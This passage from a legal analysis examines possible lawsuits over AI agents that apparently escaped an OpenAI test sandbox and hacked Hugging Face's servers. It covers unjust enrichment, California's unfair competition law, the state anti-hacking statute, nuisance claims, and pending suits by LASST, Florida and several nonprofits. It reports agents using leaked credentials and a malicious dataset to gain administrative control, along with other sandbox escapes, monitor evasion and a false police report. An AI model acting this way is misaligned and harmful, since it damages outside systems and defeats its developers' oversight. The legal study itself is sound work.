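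The agents also used 41 of Hugging Face's server workers. If they kept all 41 busy for three full days, and renting one costs $3 an hour, the bill would be $8,856 (41 × 72 × $3), which is probably far less than Hugging Face spent on repairs. The four private code repositories the agents took could be worth more, but only if OpenAI used them.

Claimants have won much larger sums over stolen information. *Unjust Enrichment in the USA*, Gergen's survey of a year's cases, describes two in which businesses won substantial verdicts based on a competitor's gain, although they couldn't prove any harm to themselves. In one, *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), Tata's employees had used a login they weren't entitled to and downloaded thousands of confidential documents about Epic's health-records software. A federal appeals court upheld a $140 million award for the research and development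 costs Tata had avoided. Hugging Face would have to show that its files gave OpenAI a similar head start.

The biggest gain might be the money OpenAI saved by running the test with weak monitoring, the kind of saving that Gordon-Tapiero counts as a gain. There is some precedent for this. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), an egg company used another man's egg-washing machine for three years without asking, and Washington's Supreme Court let him recover based on the labour costs the company had saved.

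But the egg company saved money by using the claimant's machine, whereas OpenAI saved money by not watching its own agents closely enough. It would have saved just as much if the agents had never touched Hugging Face. If that saving came at anyone's expense, it came at the expense of everyone the test put at risk. It is hard to explain why Hugging Face should collect the whole saving while the Modal customer whose application the agents hijacked gets nothing.

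The unjust enrichment claim is also in tension with the negligence claim. Hugging Face's evidence of carelessness is strongest for cheap precautions, but OpenAI saved little by skipping them, so a court would have little to take away. The saving is large only if the missing safeguard was expensive, which is also when OpenAI can best argue that leaving it out was reasonable.

Hugging Face might also argue that restarting the test on 7 July, instead of waiting for a full rebuild, helped OpenAI release products sooner. This would be hard to prove, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. Hugging Face would also need evidence that the restart affected the release or sales of GPT-5.6 Sol.

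Under the Restatement, a claimant seeking disgorgement only has to provide evidence for a reasonable estimate of the wrongdoer's net profit, and any remaining uncertainty about the amount counts against the wrongdoer. That would help Hugging Face prove the size of the gain, but Hugging Face would still have to connect the gain to the breach.

### Does the claim need a separate wrong?

Hugging Face didn't give OpenAI anything by mistake, so in practice it would have to prove that OpenAI wronged it. The obvious candidates are trespass to its computers and a breach of the federal anti-hacking law, but no human at OpenAI directed the attack, which is a problem for both. Carelessness is easier to prove, but it is an awkward basis for claiming OpenAI's profits, because the Restatement's general rule on profiting from interference with someone's rights requires conscious interference. Unjust enrichment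 therefore offers Hugging Face a different remedy, but doesn't let it easily avoid the other theories' requirements.

The amount would also depend on what OpenAI knew. If the warning signs before 7 July count as knowledge of a risk that the agents would break into other people's systems, Hugging Face could ask for OpenAI's net profit from the wrong. Otherwise, Hugging Face would probably recover only the value of what the agents used or took, which might be close to the $8,856.

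### What courts have done with these claims

The most useful American ruling for people who can't show a loss is *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020). The claimants said that Facebook had tracked their browsing on other websites after they logged out. A federal appeals court held that California law gave them an interest in Facebook's profits from their data, even if they had lost nothing, and that this interest was enough for standing. Gergen thought it perhaps the year's most consequential case in practice. A year later, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that everyone who claims damages in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm. Defendants can use that decision to attack the Facebook ruling.

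Hugging Face doesn't need that ruling because it has repair bills. Users whose private files the agents copied might need it if nobody has misused the files. They would still have to show that OpenAI profited from their data, as Facebook allegedly did by selling advertising.

Users might have a simpler claim against Hugging Face. Hu (2023), in *Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution in Data Security Law*, describes two arguments that customers make after a data breach. One is that part of the price was for security the company didn't provide, and the other is that they would not have paid if they had known how weak the security was. If $2 of a $20 monthly fee was for security, a customer using the first argument would ask for the $2. According to Hu, a growing number of these claims have survived motions to dismiss. These arguments apply to a company that took the customer's money,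 and OpenAI took none from Hugging Face's users for storing their files.

Writers and artists have brought unjust enrichment claims against AI developers for training models on their work. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, support such claims as a compromise. They argue that copyright law offers only extreme outcomes, in which creators either stop the training or get nothing. Under their proposal, developers would pay roughly the market value of the work, but creators couldn't forbid its use. A lawsuit against Anthropic has since led to a different middle outcome. In 2025 a judge held that the company's training on books was lawful but its collection of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

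American courts have often rejected the training claims because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI’s unauthorised use of protected data*, note that English law allows claims for copyright infringement and unjust enrichment together. They also describe *Millette v. OpenAI*, in which the claimant tried to avoid the problem by suing for unjust enrichment without alleging copyright infringement. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan hope to avoid it by separating the training of a model from the copying that comes before. The same rule could block a claim by Hugging Face over its copied code, but probably not one over the use of its machines.

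California's courts have also disagreed on whether unjust enrichment is a separate cause of action or only a reason for ordering restitution. Li and Lee read *Hartford Casualty v. J.R. Marketing* (2015), a California Supreme Court decision in an insurance dispute, as recognising a separate claim. In the same year, a federal appeals court said in *Astiana v. Hain Celestial* that California had no separate claim for unjust enrichment, but that judges could treat a pleading of unjust enrichment as a request for restitution under an implied contract. A careful lawyer would plead both. The dispute affects the label more than the result, because under either approach the claimant must explain why the defendant should not keep the money.

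In *Garcia*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's suicide, the unjust enrichment count survived the motion to dismiss. His mother said that the defendants had benefited from his subscription fees and personal data. The case settled, so no court decided whether keeping those benefits was unjust or what his data was worth. The fees alone would have been very small compared with damages for a death.

### Deleting the model

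Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy an AI model instead of paying over its profits, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) traces the remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused of deceptively collecting Facebook users' data. The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The FTC has used the remedy in at least nine settlements since.

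Christina Lee distinguishes two versions of the remedy. Regulators first used it against models built with unlawfully collected data. Deleting such a model takes away the product of the wrong, much as ordinary disgorgement takes away the profit. Some regulators and claimants now also want to delete models because of the harm they do in use, even if the developer built them lawfully. Lee compares this second version to a product recall.

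Lee thinks deletion is often the wrong remedy in either form. Several companies may have contributed to one AI system, and many others may depend on it, so deleting a model can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong while doing little to the wrongdoer. A deletion order may also fail to cover the model that did the harm. She points out that this may have happened with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC accused it of unfairly using an AI system supplied by another company, and ordered it to delete models derived from the data Rite Aid had collected.

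Her criticism also applies to the Hugging Face breach. An order to delete the copied files, and anything OpenAI had trained on them, would closely match the wrong. Deleting GPT-5.6 Sol would hurt customers who had nothing to do with the test. Deleting the research model would hurt fewer people, but OpenAI could train another one like it and run it in the same sandbox. Hugging Face would be safer if a court ordered OpenAI to fix the sandbox.

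## The case for unfair competition and consumer protection law

The first lawsuits over AI agents' own conduct ask courts to order developers to change what they do, rather than to pay damages. In September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI from breaking into other people's computers through its agents. In November four other nonprofits asked the same court to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI. Both suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

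The UCL has played a smaller part in suits over what chatbots do to their users. Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI*, the complaint by Adam Raine's parents, lists it fifth, after two products liability claims and two negligence claims. The UCL doesn't provide the damages that grieving parents want. It is more useful to a campaign group that wants to stop the conduct. Such a group can't sue in negligence over damage to someone else's servers, but it can sue under the UCL if it has suffered a small financial loss of its own. The UCL also applies whether or not the company sold anything, so it can cover tests of a model that OpenAI kept in-house.

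Unfair competition law began by protecting traders, who could sue a rival for passing off its goods as theirs. California gradually extended it to consumers. In *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* (1972), debtors accused a collection agency of suing them in the wrong counties, where they would struggle to defend themselves. The debtors were not business competitors, but the California Supreme Court allowed their claim, holding that the state's unfair competition statute covers any business practice that is forbidden by law.

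### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

A claimant needs to satisfy only one of the three branches. Under the **unlawful** branch, the UCL lets a claimant sue a business for breaking another statute or regulation. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, relying on a criminal statute that it had no power to enforce directly.

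A practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. California's courts haven't settled on a single test for cases that don't involve competitors. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether it offends a policy found in a particular statute or regulation. Still others ask whether it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. OpenAI's decision to run its hacking test without live alarms looks unfair under all three, because an alarm would have cost little, the state has a clear policy against hacking, and Hugging Face didn't know OpenAI was running the test. A judge decides such claims without a jury.

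A practice is **fraudulent** if it is likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. But a private claimant must have relied on the deception, and Hugging Face didn't rely on anything OpenAI said about its test.

A court can dismiss claims under one branch and keep a claim under another in the same case. When writers sued OpenAI for training its models on their books, a federal judge dismissed their "unlawful" and "fraudulent" claims but kept the "unfair" one, according to Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed* (2024). Five months later she dismissed that one too because it duplicated a federal copyright claim, according to Akin Gump's *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). This rule is less of a risk for LASST, since breaking into a computer is a different wrong from copying a book.

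### *LASST v. OpenAI*

LASST sued OpenAI's operating company and the foundation behind it on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's view that this seems to be the first public lawsuit to seek to make a developer answer in court for damage done by its own rogue AI. Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that the group sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action.

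Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. LASST alleges that on 10 and 11 July the agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, including more credentials. In under 13 hours, they allegedly went from running code on one part of the system to having administrative control of several clusters of machines. LASST also quotes an agent calling the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking".

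The law LASST borrows is California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), section 502 of the state's Penal Code. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated it in three ways:

- It knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused someone or something to access them.
- It took or used data from those systems without permission.
- It introduced a "computer contaminant". The statute defines this broadly enough to include code designed to record or transmit information without the owner's permission, so the malicious dataset may well qualify.

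Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under CDAFA itself. Hugging Face could therefore do so and claim damages. LASST owns none of the machines, so it needs the UCL to sue.

LASST also argues that OpenAI's conduct was unfair because others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, connects this argument to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. According to LASST, OpenAI was asking others to pay for protection against dangers it was helping to create. This may persuade a judge that the practice was unfair, although the letter's advice was reasonable.

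LASST is seeking three court orders. The main one would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents. The second would bar unlawful or unfair business practices in general, and the third would bar "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public." LASST also asks for its legal fees, which California courts can award to claimants who enforce an important public right.

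The two general orders may be too vague. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to have reasonable data security, because the order didn't specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to avoid unfair practices has the same problem.

LASST argues that the harm is likely to recur, citing incidents that became public after July, including attacks on RubyGems, a public library of software, and on Australian government websites. These incidents show that the Hugging Face breach was not a freak event. But the RubyGems attack took place in May and the agent got into Australia's Medicare portal in June, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's newer safeguards work.

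OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit". No ruling in the case is known.

### Did OpenAI act "knowingly"?

California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts. A defendant doesn't have to know that its act is illegal, and LASST doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted the breach. But OpenAI can argue that it didn't know the main fact, that its agents were inside Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI didn't connect them to the intrusion until 20 July.

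According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that willful blindness requires more than recklessness. The defendant must believe that a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

The events of May and June only partly fit that definition. OpenAI's staff knew that agents had reached the internet without permission and later taken over an internal server, but they may not have known that agents were entering other companies' systems. The repairs of 5 and 6 July look more like an inadequate attempt to solve the problem than an effort to avoid learning about it. LASST's case would be much stronger if discovery produced a message in which an employee warned that agents might be attacking outsiders and a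 manager decided not to check.

LASST also alleges that the agents acted knowingly. Some wrote that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", which would be strong evidence of knowledge against a human intruder. For it to count against OpenAI, a judge would have to treat what the agents wrote as the company's own knowledge. For that, LASST relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can answer that the section only bars a defence, and that LASST still has to prove knowledge as part of its claim.

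If that argument fails, LASST can still use the "unfair" branch, which doesn't require knowledge. That may be the better claim, although most of the complaint is about hacking.

The word "knowingly" also weakens the main order LASST wants. If OpenAI really knew nothing about the break-in, it could have obeyed that order throughout July and the breach would still have happened. An order to monitor agents' internet traffic live, or to stop a test after any escape, would protect outsiders better and be easier for a judge to enforce.

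### Is staff time a loss?

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses with suits over trivial violations, so California's voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property as a result of the challenged practice.

According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff put aside other projects for "dozens of hours" to explain the Hugging Face breach to officials, campaign groups and the public. LASST has given three briefings on the breach.

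The leading case on this kind of loss is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association objected to a policy that let the health insurer Aetna punish doctors for referring patients outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, including advising doctors. California's Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property, because the association paid for it and would otherwise have used it on something else. For such costs to count, the organisation must have had its mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the costs must be separate from those of suing or preparing to sue.

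LASST spent fewer hours, but that shouldn't matter much because even a small economic loss is enough. OpenAI has a better argument about the purpose of those hours. LASST is a legal advocacy group that sued about ten weeks after the breach became public, so OpenAI will ask how much of the work was preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI can also argue that explaining AI incidents to regulators is part of such a group's normal work. LASST can reply that advising doctors is also part of a medical association's normal work. Still, Aetna's policy directly affected the association's members, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a company that LASST does not represent.

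LASST will probably survive a motion to dismiss for lack of standing, but it might lose later if its time records are poor. It would have had a harder time in federal court, where *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) held that an organisation can't create standing by spending money on research and advocacy against something it opposes. That decision does not bind California's courts.

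### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed their complaint.

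According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint attacks five practices as unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
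4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim has the most legal support, since the nonprofits can borrow CDAFA as LASST does. The companies will still dispute the word "deploying", because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. No statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence, so to stop the research, the nonprofits must persuade the judge that it is unfair or, as they also argue, a public nuisance.

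Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such remarks make it hard for a company to claim that nobody foresaw the danger, but Altman's sounds like a joke and Amodei's figure is a personal estimate. A judge balancing harm against benefit would need evidence of how likely a disaster is and how much a freeze would reduce that likelihood.

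The judge would also have to weigh the benefits of the research, including new medicines and better defences against hackers, and ask whether developers outside the case, whom the judge can't order to stop, would carry on. The nonprofits can reply that a risk to everyone's life outweighs almost any commercial benefit, even if the probability is well below 25%. That reply has some force, but it depends on numbers on which experts differ enormously.

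California judges can decline to decide a UCL case that would draw them into complex policy questions better suited to a legislature or regulator. The companies will surely ask them to do so, and will also point out that the state has already legislated on catastrophic AI risk and chose to make large developers publish their safety policies instead of banning their research. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that judges may not use the UCL to condemn what the legislature has permitted, but it also said that the legislature's failure to forbid something is not permission. The legislature presumably expected developers to keep developing models when it required them to publish safety policies, but it did not clearly permit every way of doing so.

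Drafting the order would be hard too. A judge would have to decide, for example, whether an engineer who uses a chatbot to fix a bug in training software is engaged in recursive self-improvement. The judge could avoid this problem by issuing a much narrower order, such as one requiring an outside expert to approve the containment of hacking tests. The claims about hacking and escape could support such an order because they concern conduct that has already happened.

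The nonprofits must also show that each practice cost them money. Staff time spent on a real break-in is fairly easy to connect to the fourth practice, but time spent on concerns about superintelligence is harder to distinguish from ordinary campaigning.

In a separate case, reported in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow their AI development. A court-ordered freeze would be less open to that objection, since companies that obey an order are not making a deal with one another.

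Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the nonprofits' case by 13 November, and none is known since.

### Why private claimants can't take the profits

A private claimant who wins under the UCL can get an injunction and restitution, but no damages. Restitution covers only money or property that the defendant took from the claimant, or in which the claimant had a vested interest, such as unpaid wages. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), Korea Supply represented a manufacturer bidding to sell a radar system to South Korea, and would have earned a commission of over $30 million if the bid succeeded. A rival won the contract, allegedly through bribes and sexual favours, and Korea Supply asked for the rival's profits. California's Supreme Court refused, because the profits had never belonged to Korea Supply and it had only hoped to earn its commission.

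Suppose again that Hugging Face spent $3 million on repairs and that OpenAI saved $10 million through weak controls. Hugging Face could recover neither sum under the UCL, because the $3 million went to engineers and security firms rather than to OpenAI, and the $10 million was never Hugging Face's money. To get compensation, Hugging Face would have to sue under CDAFA or in tort. Korea Supply likewise kept a tort claim for interference with its expected business. A customer who bought a ChatGPT subscription because of a false safety claim would have a stronger UCL claim, because OpenAI received the fee and could return it.

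Public prosecutors have stronger remedies. They can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without showing any loss of their own, and a 2023 statute lets California's attorney general also seek disgorgement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) used the UCL against the television service Sling TV over consumers' privacy. BLB&G's *People of the State of California v. Meta* describes a May 2026 public suit seeking an injunction, penalties and restitution over scam advertisements.

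The size of a penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $1.75 million. If it counted the 41 server workers on which the agents ran commands, the maximum would be $102,500. Misleading marketing can bring far larger penalties because a company may repeat the same message many thousands of times. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Prosecutors therefore have a financial reason to prefer cases about what a company told the public.

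### The eight attorneys general

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the Hugging Face breach. Bird and seven other attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, but their suits were about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states are suing under state consumer protection laws. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violent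 attacks. OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

The states have reason to think this approach works, since their suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But settlements don't decide the law, and this one concerned social media.

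The suits combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that OpenAI misled consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe. The states must prove what the company said and that it was likely to mislead people. They have to establish whether ChatGPT was as safe as OpenAI said, but not how safe a chatbot ought to be. The second is that OpenAI designed and sold a dangerous product, which would be wrong even if the company had never advertised it. The states must show that the design caused harm and that the product's benefits did not justify the harm, so much of the dispute would resemble a products liability case.

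Claims about misleading statements are usually easier to win when the statement is specific. A federal magistrate judge in California found Anthropic's advertising about how much use its most expensive subscriptions allow "plausibly misleading" and let the claim proceed, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. A customer can compare a promised allowance with the real one. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is much harder to test, and courts often hold that no reasonable buyer relies on a company's vague praise of its own product.

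A deception claim is also a poor way to control agents. If OpenAI had advertised that its agents never leave their sandbox, it could comply with an order against deception by withdrawing the advertisement, and its agents would be just as likely to escape. And a developer that openly warns about its technology is hard to sue for deception. Amodei's 25% estimate helps the nonprofits argue that Anthropic knowingly runs an unfair risk, but it would help Anthropic rebut a claim that it had told the public its technology was harmless.

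### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can pursue both kinds of claim, because federal law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. The privacy group EPIC (2024) complained to the FTC that OpenAI had failed to show that its products met public standards for responsible AI. In late September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents.

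Those documents could matter more than anything the eight states have filed, because they may show what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. The FTC can ask for them before any lawsuit is filed, but it generally keeps such material confidential during an investigation, so Hugging Face and LASST might not see it for years.

To call the break-ins unfair, the FTC would have to show that they caused consumers substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and that no benefit outweighed it. The FTC has used this power over security failures before. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed it to pursue a hotel group whose weak security had let hackers steal guests' payment details. Wyndham had not intended the thefts, and criminals had carried them out. An FTC lawyer could argue that a developer whose own agents break in is more responsible than Wyndham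 was.

The difficulty is proving injury. Wyndham's guests faced fraudulent charges, whereas Hugging Face is a business and nobody has shown that anyone misused its users' files. The FTC could argue that copying private files is itself an injury, but its case would be stronger if an agent's break-in had cost ordinary people money.

The FTC's financial powers are also limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the U.S. Supreme Court held that it can't obtain money for consumers under the provision it mainly uses to seek injunctions. Most FTC privacy and security cases end in a settlement, often with 20 years of outside security assessments and penalties if the company breaks the agreement. Such a settlement with OpenAI could set detailed rules for hacking tests, which no private claimant has asked for.

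## The case for nuisance and trespass

Long before consumer protection statutes, public officials could ask a court to stop a public nuisance, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. Florida and the four nonprofits suing in San Francisco have now applied that idea to AI. Like a UCL claim, a nuisance claim doesn't require a sale. Another old tort, trespass to chattels, would probably be more useful to Hugging Face itself.

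### Why private nuisance rarely fits

Private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use or enjoyment of land, such as smoke or noise from a neighboring factory. Only people with a right to the land can sue. In *Hunter v. Canary Wharf* (1997), Britain's House of Lords rejected claims by people who lived in the affected homes but had no legal right to occupy them.

The Hugging Face break-in did not make the land or building that holds the company's servers any less usable. An agent that kept switching off a factory's heating or flew delivery drones over gardens all night would come closer to a nuisance. People who live beside a data centre may have a claim over its noise, but that noise would not depend on what the computers were doing.

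### Harm to the public as a whole

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Its supporters value it because it deals with harm spread so thinly that no victim would sue. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 real systems installed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. If a similar package reached 50,000 small organisations and cost each of them $400 to remove, the total would be $20 million, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over $400. An attorney general could bring a single case and ask the judge for abatement, an order making the developer stop and pay for the clean-up. Abatement money, unlike damages, goes towards ending the danger, so the state doesn't have to prove each victim's loss.

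Jack Balkin of Yale Law School applied the idea to algorithms in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017). He focused on companies that use algorithms to decide who gets a job or a loan. Those decisions affect people who were never the companies' customers, and the harm accumulates as other companies reuse the results. Balkin called this "algorithmic nuisance" and compared it to pollution, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. Since algorithms have no intentions, he thought the law should consider the harm their users impose on society instead of looking for bad intent in the algorithm.

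Balkin offered nuisance mainly as an analogy. Omri Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2019) makes a similar comparison but favors the methods of environmental regulation, such as taxes, over private lawsuits. Leslie Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023) defends public nuisance lawsuits as an imperfect but legitimate response when regulators have failed. Thomas Merrill argued in *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?* (2011) that public nuisance is a public power rather than a tort, and that legislatures should define it.

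Pollution is a good comparison for thousands of small intrusions, but a poor one for the attack on Hugging Face, which had one main victim with large and provable costs. The harder question for any claimant is whether the public shares the right at stake. A wall that collapses across a highway interferes with everyone's right to pass, but many courts would say that a bad medicine that makes 10,000 people ill interferes with no public right, because it injures each person separately.

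### *Florida v. OpenAI*

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rely on the state's consumer protection statute, others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud, and the tenth alleges public nuisance.

Florida's nuisance count relies on facts alleged in the other nine counts. The state defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". It alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged self-harm, violence and eating disorders and caused addiction and cognitive decline, particularly among teenagers. It says OpenAI knew or should have known this would happen, and that these harms interfere with the public's right to health, safety and peace. Florida wants a declaration that marketing and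 distributing ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance, money for the costs the nuisance has imposed, and an order to end it.

OpenAI responded in a statement that it had built protections for minors into its products, including age prediction and tools for parents (Route Fifty, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). In court it will surely also argue that a teenager's injury is personal, however many teenagers suffer it. Florida's broad definition of nuisance helps the state against that argument, but the nuisance count would be hard to win alone because it depends heavily on the other nine counts. If the state wins some of those, nuisance could still add a statewide order to pay for treatment or prevention, which individual damages claims would not produce.

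None of this concerns agents breaking into computers. Florida filed six weeks before the Hugging Face attack and first raised the break-ins on 28 September, when it asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language. The motion cites the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, the Medicare incident and attempted hacks of US government websites. Florida's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast," referring to OpenAI's own calls for regulation.

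The motion also relies on a news report about tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to get around monitors (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, so the figure is better evidence that a serious incident could happen again than that the public has already suffered one.

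The part of the motion about new models has a further weakness. An injunction normally addresses the wrong alleged in the complaint, and Florida's nuisance count is about conversations with ChatGPT. Stopping the development of the next model would do little for a teenager using the current one. Florida could amend its complaint to add the break-ins, but would then have to explain how attacks on a company's servers and an Australian website harmed the public in Florida.

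OpenAI told reporters after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It ended the pause on 1 October and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI can argue that this change makes an emergency order unnecessary. Florida can reply that OpenAI adopted the safeguard voluntarily and could drop it.

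By July the case was in federal court, and Florida was trying to have it returned to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim, and in September the judge sent the case back (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*), and no ruling has emerged since.

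The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a similar order. Claims Journal reports that it would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that, so the order might amount to a ban.

### The nonprofits' argument

The November suit against five AI companies also accuses them of creating a public nuisance, but its only formal claim is under the UCL. The nonprofits that brought it probably chose this route because a private claimant in an ordinary public nuisance case must have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, and a campaign group worried about a catastrophe has not. Public nuisance is both a civil wrong and a crime under California's codes, so the nonprofits can argue that it makes the companies' practices "unlawful" under the UCL. They need only a small economic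 loss to sue under that law.

The best examples involve public services. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall protecting Georgia's vote counts. An agent that floods a police tip line with false reports interferes with something everybody relies on, much as the collapsed wall does. A single false report probably wouldn't cause that kind of interference, and reading vote counts without paying certainly wouldn't.

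Most of the suit, though, is about a disaster that hasn't happened. Courts can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they usually want proof that the harm is very likely. The nonprofits could cite *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court closed a toxic waste site above an abandoned mine and ordered its owner to dig up the waste, although nobody had been hurt. One judge added that a lower probability should justify an order if the possible harm is terrible enough, which is what the nonprofits argue. But the experts in *Wilsonville* could study the soil, the mine and the chemicals, and experts have nothing comparable to study when estimating the chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control.

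The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, damages would be worth little after the incident, and that is a good reason to prefer a court order beforehand.

### The record in cases about products

Public authorities have tried this theory on tobacco, guns, lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

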